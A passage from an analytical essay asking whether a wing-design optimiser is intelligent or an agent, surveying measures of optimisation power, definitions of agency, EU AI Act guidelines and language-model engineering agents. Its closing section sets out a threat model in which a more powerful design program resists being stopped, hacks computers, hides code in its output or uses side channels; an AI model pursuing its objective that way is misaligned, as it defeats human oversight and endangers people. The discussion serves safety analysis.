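| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1r | 2 bits | 26 bits | 99 bits |
| 2r | 18 bits | 192 bits | 720 bits |
| 10r | 60 bits | 638 bits | 2,392 bits |

The number of variables matters as much as the radius. Lyu and colleagues' wing with 192 variables had only 0.6 counts more drag than their wing with 720, but for the same R/r, the 720-variable problem scores nearly four times as many bits.

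Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, calls the measurement of optimisation power "fairly objective" for programs of this kind, because the possibilities are explicit and anyone can compare the result with a random one. This is true only after people have fixed the variables and their ranges. The measurement also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is instead the wings that other skilled teams would get from the same simulator and the SNOPT optimiser, about half of them would be at least as good, so the optimisation power is about one bit.

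*How to measure optimisation power* raises another difficulty: the number of bits reflects how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. In the bowl, excess drag grows with the square of the distance from the bottom, so reducing it from 0.4 counts to 0.1 halves the distance. This adds 720 bits but reduces drag by 0.3 counts.

The measure also does not account for effort. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that an exhaustive search would therefore usually score highest. Yudkowsky responds by dividing the optimisation power by the resources used, and the wing optimiser does very well on this ratio. Even with the smallest baseline for 720 variables, random sampling would need about 6 × 10²⁹ designs to match a 99-bit result, while SNOPT took 745 rounds.

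But in *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so power or efficiency in a single field is not enough. The wing optimiser is efficient but works in only one domain, so it does not meet this definition.

### Universal intelligence

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made breadth the centre of their definition. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal version has an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and so on. The agent's universal intelligence is

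Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1. Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the total. Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data.

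A design optimiser fits the scheme if each proposed design is an action, the simulator's output is the observation, and lower drag earns more reward. If the shortest program for the wing problem, including the flow simulator, is 100,000 bits long, a perfect performance would add 2^(−100,000) to the optimiser's score. A crude learner that earned only a hundredth of the available reward in some 20-bit environment would add vastly more, about 10⁻⁸. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation.

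SNOPT alone would do better than the wing optimiser, because it can work on any smooth function given its values and slopes. But it is a static search, which relies on the same design always getting the same score, and that is not true in some very simple environments. One of Legg and Hutter's examples rewards the agent only when its action differs from the one before, so a program that settles on a single action earns nothing from then on.

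Another example is a playground slide. In round k, the agent can rest at the bottom for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in round k+1 for a reward of 2^(−(k+1)). Starting from round 1, resting forever earns 1/16, while climbing at every opportunity earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which is 1/3. A search that compares actions by their immediate score will choose to rest. An engineer could avoid this by treating the whole sequence of actions as one design, but would need a model of the slide that the program could run repeatedly.

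The weights are open to question. Legg and Hutter concede that nobody can compute K exactly, and that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to measure it. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless that machine is constrained in some way. For example, a language with a one-word command for "run the wing benchmark" would give the wing optimiser an excellent score. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple reference machines, which would presumably exclude such a language. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Dropping Occam's razor would not help the wing optimiser much, because any weighting that covers many kinds of environment puts most of the weight on tasks the optimiser can't do.

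### Skill-acquisition efficiency

François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, however many tasks the test includes, because people can make a machine skilled by building in knowledge or supplying enormous amounts of practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is how much the final test requires something other than what worked in training. Of two systems with the same priors and experience, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

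Chollet states these quantities in terms of program length. If S is the shortest program that solves a task well enough, H(S) is its length, and H(S | system) is the length of the shortest program that can produce S when given the untrained system, then

priors = [H(S) − H(S | system)] / H(S)

For example, if S takes 10,000 bits from scratch but only 500 given the system, the priors are 0.95. The wing optimiser's priors are close to 1 because it starts with the simulator, the problem statement and a search method. It needs little more than a short instruction to search until the drag falls below 183 counts.

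This seems too harsh. Program length doesn't measure computing time, so the 20,900 processor-hours of search count for almost nothing. By the same reasoning, a mathematician who knows the axioms and the rules of proof already has most of every theorem that follows from them.

Generalisation difficulty is a more serious problem for the wing optimiser. Chollet's formula for it is H(S | T)/H(S), where T is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training. If T also passes the final test, the difficulty is zero. The wing optimiser's final test is the same drag calculation it used during optimisation, so it has nothing to generalise to. Drela's bumpy airfoils show how badly a design can perform when tested at a lift coefficient that the objective left out.

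SNOPT does not acquire skills from one problem to the next. It starts afresh each time, so its hundredth wing would take about as many rounds as its first. DeepMind's learned simulator has a better claim to intelligence because it learned to generalise modestly, handling tools unlike any in its training data.

Chollet says of a program with hand-written answers that "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". That description only partly fits the wing optimiser, since no engineer chose the 720 displacements. He also stresses that his definition is meant to be useful for research, not the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. A system that fails Chollet's test might therefore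 still be intelligent in some other sense.

### No single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that ranking minds on a single scale requires arbitrary choices. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many kinds of goals and environments, and nobody has a correct list of them or correct weights for them. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally plausible one might give a very different number. They add that humans are narrow too, since people do badly in the deep sea or at calculating a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and that "there is no sharp break between the narrow and the general".

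By this standard the wing optimiser has some intelligence, because it uses information, in the form of gradients, to reach a goal. Engineers set that goal, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel say this is true of AI systems generally and do not disqualify them for it. The standard is so low that a thermostat probably meets it too, so we learn little about the wing optimiser in particular by applying it.

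Even without a single scale, it is reasonable to call one system more capable than another if it can do everything the other can and more. By this standard, an engineer with a computer and a copy of SNOPT is more capable than SNOPT alone. An engineer without a computer cannot be ranked against SNOPT this way. The program is far better at adjusting 720 heights and the engineer is better at nearly everything else, so there may be no good answer to which is more intelligent overall.

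### Whether SNOPT is general

SNOPT is harder to classify than the wing optimiser because the same code could plan a spacecraft's trajectory or choose the investments in a portfolio, once somebody had written the fuel used or the financial risk as a function of a list of numbers. That looks a lot like efficient optimisation across domains, which is how Yudkowsky defines intelligence.

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out any general optimiser. The best-known one, by Wolpert and Macready, applies to finite sets of designs and possible scores. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (Alabert, Caballero and colleagues, 2014) explains that, under this theorem, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to designs.

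An example with three designs in a row, A, B and C, shows why. Each has either high or low drag, which gives eight possible cases. A program is allowed to test two designs, and the goal is to find one with low drag.

| Designs tested | All eight cases | Six cases where B matches at least one neighbour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | Succeeds in 6 | Succeeds in 4 |
| A, then C | Succeeds in 6 | Succeeds in 5 |

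Across all eight cases, every choice of designs to test does equally well, even if the program looks at the first result before choosing the second. The last column leaves out the two cases where B differs from both neighbours, as a rough way of assuming that similar designs have similar drag. Under that assumption, spreading the tests out works better.

The No Free Lunch theorem is a poor argument that SNOPT is narrow, because a human engineer's average performance over every conceivable problem is also no better than random guessing. Wolpert (2020) says in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that the theorems do not imply that all problems should be treated as equally likely, and Chollet notes that the problems that matter in our universe are a special subset. For designs described by real numbers, such as surface heights, Alabert and colleagues found that under mild conditions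 the result holds only in trivial cases, for instance when every design has the same score. A computer rounds the heights to finitely many values, so the original theorem still applies to what the program handles. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* concludes that the conditions for such theorems "can not be expected to be fulfilled".

Wolpert's explanation of why a search succeeds does apply to wings. A search method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems people give it. SNOPT suits smooth problems with accurate gradients. It worked on the wing because drag changes smoothly enough with shape, the adjoint solver supplied good gradients, and Lyu and colleagues chose variables and constraints that kept the problem in this form. The same kind of search could settle on the worse option when choosing between a winglet that bends up and one that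 bends down.

Chollet's test of developer-aware generalisation is useful for judging whether the generality belongs to the code or to the people. To pass, a system must handle situations that neither it nor its developers have met before. SNOPT passes in a limited way. Its programmers had presumably never seen this wing problem, and the code solved it without changes. But someone first had to translate the problem into an objective, constraints and gradients, and doing so meant handling most of the novelty.

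If Lyu and colleagues had used another reliable gradient method, they would probably have ended up with much the same wing, since searches from three random starting shapes all ended near the same minimum. If they had left out the lift constraint or the viscosity, the same code would have produced a different and worse wing. SNOPT is general in the way a pocket calculator is. A calculator can add money or distances without distinguishing them, because arithmetic applies to both. SNOPT does something much harder than addition, but its range also comes mostly from the mathematics and from people who recognise where it applies.

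This reflects how engineers use SNOPT today, and it could change. If a language model wrote the problem statement, ran SNOPT, noticed an absurd wing and corrected the constraints, the combined system would have a much better claim to generality, even though SNOPT's code would be unchanged.

### The argument over the word

The best case for calling a design optimiser intelligent rests on its results. The wing optimiser found a shape that no expert had foreseen, in a space far too large to search blindly. This fits a definition quoted in the literature. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* cites the AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum, who define intelligence as the power to quickly find an adequate solution in what looks beforehand like "an immense search space". People would have called the same wing brilliant if a person had designed it by hand, and it seems unfair to deny that the machine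 is intelligent just because its method is known.

It is hard to dispute that the shape was unforeseen, but this shows little about whether the optimiser is intelligent. Water running downhill also finds valleys that nobody has mapped. The size of the space, which has 720 dimensions, is mainly a difficulty for people. The space is a smooth bowl, so a program with gradients only has to keep descending.

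This reply may rule out human thought too, if a process stops being intelligent as soon as someone finds it easy to describe. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky observes that a problem that stumps one mind may be easy for another, and that chess might look like water running downhill to a sufficiently advanced mind. Lenat and Feigenbaum's definition avoids this problem because it is based on how the search space looks to observers, but then the answer depends on who the observer is.

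The comparison with a person has a different weakness. Chollet disagrees with the "AI effect", the writer Pamela McCorduck's complaint that whenever a computer does something impressive, critics say it isn't thinking. Nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, and would probably be good at learning other things. A chess program's skill is no evidence of such an ability. Similarly, a person who shaped the wing by hand would almost certainly know something about structures, manufacturing and why anyone wants low drag, but the optimiser's success doesn't imply that it knows any of this.

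The argument against calling the wing optimiser intelligent is that it cannot frame a problem, question it or transfer what it has found to another one, and that intelligence requires these abilities. The claim about its abilities is nearly right. SNOPT does calculate multipliers for the constraints, which show how much drag a slightly looser limit would save. This is useful for questioning the problem, but an engineer has to read the multipliers and decide what to do. Some design optimisers can also transfer what they have learned, by reusing a learned simulator for a new objective.

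It is less clear that intelligence requires all these abilities. Many animals have impressive skills within a narrow range, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, and people don't usually conclude that such animals lack intelligence. Someone who denies that optimisers are intelligent can make the weaker claim that *general* intelligence requires framing, questioning and transferring problems. That claim is much more plausible, but it is compatible with most of what the other side says.

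After these concessions, the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word. The wing optimiser is very good at solving one kind of problem and has no general intelligence. Calling it "intelligent" without saying which kind is unhelpful, because a listener will reasonably expect it to notice that a wing tip is too thin to build. Calling it "not intelligent" can also mislead, if listeners conclude that experts can predict what it finds.

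### The definition in EU law

The European Union's AI Act covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act's definition does not mention intelligence except in the term "AI system" itself. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how to apply the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

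Much of the guidance seems to cover the wing optimiser. A system's objective may be to optimise a cost function. A system has enough autonomy if it takes manual inputs and produces an output that no person specified exactly, and it need not keep learning after release. Paragraph 39 lists "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that AI systems use to infer.

Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods. The Commission reasons that they do not go beyond "basic data processing", and suggests that many years of established use may be a sign of this. Paragraph 43 gives examples from physics, excluding systems that use machine learning to estimate parameters for an established physical model or to speed up a traditional simulation, such as learned approximations of turbulence and cloud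 processes that make weather forecasts faster.

Applied to the programs in the earlier sections, this gives some odd results.

| Program | Likely status under the guidelines | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNOPT with a flow simulator | Unclear, probably outside | Paragraph 39 lists optimisation, but the method is long established and follows rules that people wrote |
| Machine-learned correction to a turbulence model | Outside | Very close to the example in paragraph 43 |
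| Neural network that replaces the flow simulator | Probably outside if its purpose is speed | It accelerates a traditional simulation, although it learned from data |

The neural network is the strangest case, because it was trained by supervised learning, which the guidelines also treat as a standard AI technique. Paragraph 45 tries to explain the difference by saying that the excluded systems may adjust themselves, but only to compute more efficiently, not to adjust their decision-making models "in an intelligent way". This explanation depends on the word "intelligent", which the definition does not use.

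In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties responded to the version that the Commission published in February 2025. The wording it criticised is still in the version dated 29 July. The council points to a recital of the Act under which learning, reasoning or modelling is enough to take a system beyond basic data processing. The guidelines exclude some optimisation systems even though they describe them as able to infer. The council calls the test based on years of use "bizarre". It also argues that logistic regression, one of the methods named in paragraph 42, is still covered by the Act when an authority uses it to make decisions about people.

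In *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, the law firm Linklaters finds the exclusion of optimisation odd because many AI tools are "inherently just solving optimisation problems". It adds that the physics exclusion seems to depend on a subjective view of a system's purpose rather than on its technology.

Both criticisms are sound if the guidelines are meant to define artificial intelligence, but they matter less if the aim is to decide which software needs regulating, because a system's purpose affects the harm it can do. A turbulence model used to speed up a forecast carries very different risks from a similar model used to decide who receives benefits. But the Act already sorts systems by risk in other articles, so the definition did not need to.

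The classification probably changes little for a wing designer. The European Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the EU's AI Act, and Linklaters regards the question as largely academic outside the few heavily regulated uses.

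## What separates a design optimiser from an agent

Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimisers into two kinds. A selection process can try any candidate, see how good it is, then try others and output the best. A control process gets only one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors and adjusts its course as it flies. Each adjustment changes where the missile can still go, and it can't return to the launcher to try another route.

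Five systems make useful test cases for this distinction and for definitions of an agent:

- a finished wing
- a thermostat connected to a heater
- the wing optimiser, which is SNOPT together with its simulator and problem statement
- a flow controller, here an imagined neural network that learned in simulation to read pressure sensors on a wing and adjust small air jets, and that stopped learning once installed
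- a team of language-model agents that sets up and runs fluid simulations

The wing optimiser is a clear case of selection. It can simulate any shape that its variables describe, and a shape's drag does not depend on which shapes the program tried before. Nobody flies the intermediate designs, so if a step makes the wing worse, the program discards it and loses only computing time.

Choosing which shape to simulate next is different, because the program can't recover the time a poor choice takes. Demski therefore describes a clever search as containing a controller that aims to find a good candidate quickly. Bayesian optimisation is an example, since it uses all the results so far to choose each run. The controller matters more as simulations take longer. The program could check every design if simulations were instant, but if it had no time to run any, it would have to output a single untested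 design, which is pure control.

The nesting can also go the other way, with a search inside a control process. Playing a chess game is control because the program can't take back a move, but it picks each move by searching many possible continuations.

Demski has no precise definition of selection and control. One candidate is that in control every choice counts, whereas in selection only the final output does. By this definition, a gambler choosing repeatedly between slot machines faces a control problem, even though the machines never change. An airline that tested each trial wing on passenger flights would also face one, even if it used the same search method and shapes as a design optimiser, because every bad wing would waste fuel. But Demski rejects this definition as incomplete, since natural selection is obviously selection and yet seems to work "online", as events unfold.

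### Searching a model or the world

*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* proposes a related distinction based on where the candidates are. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They can compare the rocks on a balance, keeping the best so far. Or they can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search the list. The search procedure is the same, but the first search is in the world (the "territory") and the second is in a model of it (the "map").

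A model takes effort to build, but people can reuse it for other tasks, as DeepMind did with its learned simulator. A model also adds sources of error, such as a badly calibrated scale or a wrong entry in the spreadsheet. The wing optimiser searches entirely in a simulator, which is a model, so it inherits all the simulator's errors. A thermostat works directly on the room and needs no model of how the room heats up.

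The essay claims that its distinction is usually the right way to understand selection and control, because alternatives to what actually happened exist only in a model. Wind-tunnel searches are a problem for this claim, because the Berlin students could always return to an earlier plate shape and so were selecting among physical plates. Language models can now guide such searches too. *Towards an AI Fluid Scientist* (2025) reports experiments on real flows that found how fast to vibrate one cylinder to reduce the movement of another behind it.

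A commenter on the essay correctly objects that a model is physical too, so the two searches differ only in where they store information. That difference still matters for safety, because air separating from a simulated wing only produces a bad score, while separation on a real wing can endanger people nearby.

### Internal search or return after a disturbance

*Risks from Learned Optimization* is a 2019 work on trained systems that might run their own searches. As quoted in *Selection vs Control*, it defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or similar for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Good results alone don't make something an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but people optimised it for that job, and it doesn't search for anything itself.

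Daniel Filan used the example of a bottle cap to show that some definitions of optimisation are too broad. Neither a bottle cap nor a finished wing meets the structural definition, because neither searches for anything. The wing optimiser clearly meets it, since it searches through lists of 721 numbers for the one that gives the least drag. Thermostats and plants do not, and Demski considers leaving out plants a serious omission. A plant achieves complicated goals in complicated surroundings without any apparent search, and Demski thinks a powerful system of that kind could also be badly misaligned.

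In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint looks at what a whole physical system does and ignores its internal structure. An optimising system moves towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so if something disturbs it on the way. A bottle and its cap are not an optimising system, because a water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

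Flint's simplest program finds the square root of two by gradient descent on (x² − 2)². At x = 1, the gradient is −4, so with a step size of 0.001 the next estimate is 1.004. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the following steps correct it. Flint defines the basin, the set of starting points that lead to the root, as every number the computer can store. This is too broad, because from −1 the program goes to the negative root, and from anything above about 22.4 its estimates grow without limit.

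The wing optimiser is similar. Lyu and colleagues' random starting shapes were in effect large disturbances, yet the program still reached nearly the same wing. In Bons and colleagues' winglet problem, a disturbance could move the search from the winglet-up optimum to the winglet-down one. Flint's definition allows this because a system can have several target states. The optimiser is also easy to redirect. Reversing the sign of the objective would make it search for high drag, whereas no comparably small change would make a ball in a valley roll somewhere else.

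In Flint's scheme, a system can optimise without being a goal-directed agent. Examples are a tree that regrows after losing a branch and a ball that rolls back to the bottom of its valley. Even a finished wing is an optimising system in a trivial sense, because it springs back after a gust bends it. But it doesn't tend towards low drag, and any dent in it would remain.

### Explaining behaviour by a goal

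Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of predicting what a system does. A device description gives its output for each input. An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system acts more or less rationally to achieve it. Let M_d and M_g be the probabilities that the two kinds of description assign to the observed behaviour. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

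P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

In one version, each extra bit in a description halves its prior weight. If the shortest description of a system as a device takes 120 bits, the shortest description of its goal takes 100, and both predict its behaviour exactly, the odds in favour of an agent are about 2²⁰, or a million, to one.

Some of their informal examples come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A falling stone is a device, because Newton's laws predict its path better than assuming it wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is "on the knife edge", since "heat when cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. For the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, a device description would be a huge list of weights, while the goal of winning at Go is short to state. The flow controller is probably an agent by the same reasoning.

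Whether the wing optimiser counts as an agent depends on which behaviour the observer wants to explain. Listing the final wing takes about 7,200 bits, at ten bits per number. For someone who already has the simulator, describing it as "the lowest-drag wing within these constraints" may take far fewer, which favours treating the optimiser as an agent. But the goal is a poor guide to the trial shapes, because a perfectly rational agent that knew the simulator's equations would go straight to the best wing. An observer could predict every trial shape from SNOPT's code.

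*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises the test for considering only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could count as an agent, because it is perfectly placed to stop the water. A finished wing could pass for the same reason if its shape counts as an action. There is also little evidence of how the test works in practice. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tried it only in small grid worlds.

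### Adapting when actions have different effects

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and with probability 0.3 if it goes left.

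Suppose a mouse goes right because the cheese is usually there. If someone usually put the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that had learned of the change would go left. It would also go left if it had learned that the ice usually carried it to the side it hadn't chosen. A further check is to make the mouse end up in the same place whatever it chooses. If moving the cheese then no longer changes its choice, the mouse had been choosing for the sake of the result.

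A thermostat fails the test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. The flow controller also fails, because its training is over and its policy is fixed. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, and retraining would have produced a different controller. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a thermostat together with its designers, or a learned policy together with its training process, as an agent.

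The wing optimiser gets a different verdict at each of three boundaries.

SNOPT alone is not an agent, because its rule for using gradients is as fixed as a thermostat's rule for using temperatures. Suppose a fault reverses every change that SNOPT makes to the shape, while the gradients it receives stay correct. Each step now raises the drag, and SNOPT, still following the same rule, would try smaller and smaller steps and then stop.

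For SNOPT with the simulator, we can treat the final wing as the action and its simulated drag as the effect. If the engineers changed the simulated speed so that the same shapes had different drag, the program would produce a different wing. If shape had no effect on drag, the program would adjust the wing only to meet the constraints, whether it was told to minimise drag or maximise it. It passes both checks, so it is an agent with respect to simulated drag.

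Suppose the real wing's surface is rougher than the simulated one, so a different shape would be best. SNOPT would still output the same wing. Engineers who measured the drag would correct the simulator and run SNOPT again, so SNOPT, the simulator and the engineers together are an agent with respect to real drag.

The middle case is fair to the program, even though a mouse also has to learn about a change before it can respond, and Kenton and colleagues require the system to be aware of the change. The mouse can find out by trying, but the program gets information about real air only if an engineer rewrites its simulator, and then the engineer is doing the adapting.

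The middle verdict also rests on a weak definition of an agent. Kenton and colleagues contrast their definition with Ngo's much stronger idea of a goal-directed system, which includes self-awareness, planning and flexibility. Nobody would expect the wing optimiser to meet Ngo's standard.

### Language-model agents that run simulations

Agents built on language models can do some of the engineers' work. In *Engineering.ai* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a team of these agents designed a small drone wing from a written request. A "Chief Engineer" agent coordinated agents for aerodynamics, noise, structure and optimisation, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

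| Decision | Made by |
| --- | --- |
| Size, metal, range of speeds and safety factor | The user |
| Four standard airfoils to compare, in 12 flow simulations | Chief Engineer agent |
| A score with 60% weight on lift-to-drag ratio and 40% on quietness | Chief Engineer agent |
| Ranges for the internal dimensions, giving 432 structures to simulate | Structural agent |
| Use of a Gaussian process and Bayesian optimisation | Optimisation agent |
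| Spar width 1.902 mm, rib thickness 1.717 mm, shell thickness 1.592 mm | Bayesian optimisation |

The agents may have had less freedom than this suggests, because the paper's outline of the general workflow already includes the 60% and 40% weights, the 432 structures and the Gaussian process.

The whole process took two to three hours. The surrogate model predicted a stress of 224 megapascals for the final wing, 18% below the 274 of the best simulated structure, at almost the same weight. But the prediction had an uncertainty of 51 megapascals, about as large as the improvement.

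The choice of airfoil is also doubtful. The winner, NACA 4412, had the highest lift-to-drag ratio, 28.9, at 4° and 35 metres per second, but no other airfoil was run at that angle and speed. The noise model gave all four airfoils the same 135.8 decibels at 25 metres per second, which is around the threshold of pain and hard to believe for a wing 20 centimetres long. A good engineer would have suspected the noise model, but the team concluded from the identical figures that noise depends on speed and chose the airfoil on aerodynamics alone.

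Later systems check their results more carefully. *AI CFD Scientist* (Somasekharan, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to inspect images of each simulated flow. These inspections caught 14 of 16 planted faults that the solver's own checks had missed. In a comparison of four turbulence models on flow over a step, they also revealed an error in the code that measured where the flow reattaches, and the system withheld a ranking of the models.

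In another task, the same system had to change a turbulence model so that its wall friction matched a detailed simulation of flow over a hill. The agents proposed a change to the equations or constants, ran it, and kept it if the error fell. After 44 rounds the error was 7.89% lower. This process is much like an evolution strategy, except that a language model proposes the changes. The best correction acts in four patches at fixed positions along the hill, so, like a map from field inversion, it can't be expected to work on a different shape.

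Most systems leave the numerical search to an ordinary optimiser. In *TurboAgent* (2026), a planning agent turns a request for a compressor into an objective, and an optimisation agent can then run a genetic algorithm on it. Fazliani and colleagues have one language model propose a shape and another write the program that refines it. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to set up the problem and replan after failures, while two optimisers chose the layout and dimensions of a floating wind-turbine foundation. The resulting foundation needs 8.1% less steel per megawatt than one that more than 200 people developed over two years. The China Classification Society approved the new foundation in principle after three rounds of questions and some refinements, but detailed design is still to come.

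*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared a language-model agent with numerical optimisers. The task in each run was to design a wing with 38 variables for one of three lift values, using up to 4,096 surrogate predictions and 32 full simulations. Each simulation took about 30 processor-hours, and 60% of all requests returned no score, usually because the program could not build a usable mesh. The agent, running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, could study a dataset of wings, write code, fit its own models and run any optimiser. The table gives the lift-to-drag ratio of the best wing found, averaged over ten runs.

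| Method | Low lift | Medium lift | High lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language-model agent | 18.23 | 33.04 | 30.24 |
| CMA-ES, learning from failures | 16.76 (six runs succeeded) | 33.04 | 31.64 |
| Differential evolution, learning from failures | 17.52 | 31.09 | 27.05 |

The agent did about as well as the best optimisers. The small differences between them don't establish a ranking, because the agent started with different information and the comparison didn't control for computing time. Making the agent write reflections or compare plans did not consistently help in the first four simulations.

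The agent's actions between simulations are more relevant to agency. In one run it used CMA-ES on the surrogate, found that the predictions were too optimistic, and added a penalty for wings unlike those in the dataset. In the next simulation, the ratio rose from 33.15 to 33.40. In another run, a wing failed to mesh, so the agent reduced the sweep and added a check on mesh quality. The next wing worked and scored 16.04, but the one after it scored 15.74, even though the surrogate had rated it higher. Engineers make these kinds of repair when an optimiser exploits a surrogate.

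### The tests side by side

| System | Selection or control | Searches internally for an explicit objective | Returns to its target after a disturbance | Agent or device | Adapts if its actions have different effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finished wing | Neither | No | Only by springing back into shape | Device, unless its shape counts as an action | No |
| Thermostat | Control | No | Yes, with the room and heater | Borderline | No |
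| Wing optimiser | Selection | Yes | Yes, within the basin | Agent from its final wing, device from its trial shapes | Yes in simulation, no in real air |
| Flow controller | Control | No, unless training produced a search inside it | Yes, in conditions like those in training | Probably agent | No |
| Language-model team | Both | Yes, through the optimisers it runs | Partly, by repairing failed runs | Probably agent | Partly, if the change shows up in its results |

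The "partly" in the last column needs defending, because a language model's weights are usually as fixed as the flow controller's. Strictly speaking, the WingBench agent and SNOPT both follow an unchanging rule that turns past results into a next step, but the agent's rule can respond to more. SNOPT responds to new scores and gradients but could not recover from the reversed steps. The language-model agent rewrote its own objective when the scores turned out to be misleading, which nobody had programmed it to do in that situation. Engineering.ai is closer to SNOPT because it follows a fixed workflow with prepared remedies for known errors, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it less adaptable in unforeseen situations.

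If the boundary includes the people or training that produced each system, every answer in the last column becomes yes, even for the finished wing. The systems differ in how much the boundary must include before they can adapt. The wing needs its whole design team. The wing optimiser needs an engineer for any change its simulator leaves out. The agent in WingBench handled some surprises without help, but only within the simulations, and people had chosen its task, its tools and the final score.

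## Whether a more powerful design tool would become dangerous

The wing optimiser can hurt people only if someone builds and flies a bad wing. To test whether that would still be true of a much more powerful program, suppose the optimiser has unlimited computing power but still outputs a list of 720 surface heights. At ten bits per height, there are 2^7,200 possible wings, or about 10^2,167. The program simulates all of them and, from those that meet the constraints, outputs the one with the least drag.

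A more powerful optimiser would probably design a wing only slightly better than the old one. Lyu and colleagues' searches from different starting shapes ended within 0.1 drag counts of each other, which suggests little drag was left to remove. Unlimited computing power would improve the simulator more, because engineers could drop the turbulence model and solve the full Navier–Stokes equations for every shape. But the score would still leave out structural weight, so the wing might still be too thin to build safely.

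The danger grows when the program's output can describe more than a wing. In every row of the table below, the search is equally strong and never acts on the world itself.

| What the output can describe | Harm the best-scoring design could do | Through whom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 720 heights on one wing | The wing fails in conditions that the score left out | The manufacturer and the airline |
| Any aircraft | The same, plus noise, toxic fuel or use as a weapon | Manufacturers, airlines and armed forces |
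| Any machine | Poisonous by-products, or machinery that copies itself and that nobody can recall | Anyone able to build it |
| Any program | Breaking into other computers, or working towards its score after people want it to stop | Whoever runs it, and then the program itself |

A tool that can design more kinds of things produces designs with more effects that its score and constraints may leave out. Engineers know from experience that an aircraft needs limits on noise and fumes, but an unfamiliar machine may need limits that nobody has thought of. Fewer people may also handle a design before it can cause harm. Thousands of people spend several years building and testing an airliner, and any of them may notice a fault, but if the tool designs a program, one person can run it in a second.

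### The argument that the wing optimiser is safe

The case for not worrying about the first row has three premises:

1. The program affects the world only through its output.
2. The output can only describe a wing.
3. The score depends only on simulated physics.

If all three are true, the worst the program can do is produce a bad wing design, and misleading the engineers would not improve its score.

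The third premise is true of the wing optimiser, however much computing power it has. The score is a drag figure calculated from the flow equations, so a wing's appeal to engineers doesn't affect it. The premise would be false if the score included approval or sales. It might also be false for a program that can design any kind of machine, because the simulator might have to model the people who use the machine.

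The second premise is true because the software that receives the 720 numbers treats them as heights. At ten bits each, they take up 900 bytes, which is enough for a short piece of malicious code, but hiding code among them would not reduce the drag. The premise stops being true as soon as engineers broaden what the program can output.

The first premise is harder to judge. A running computer also gives off heat and radio waves, and a search might use these side effects if they could improve the score.

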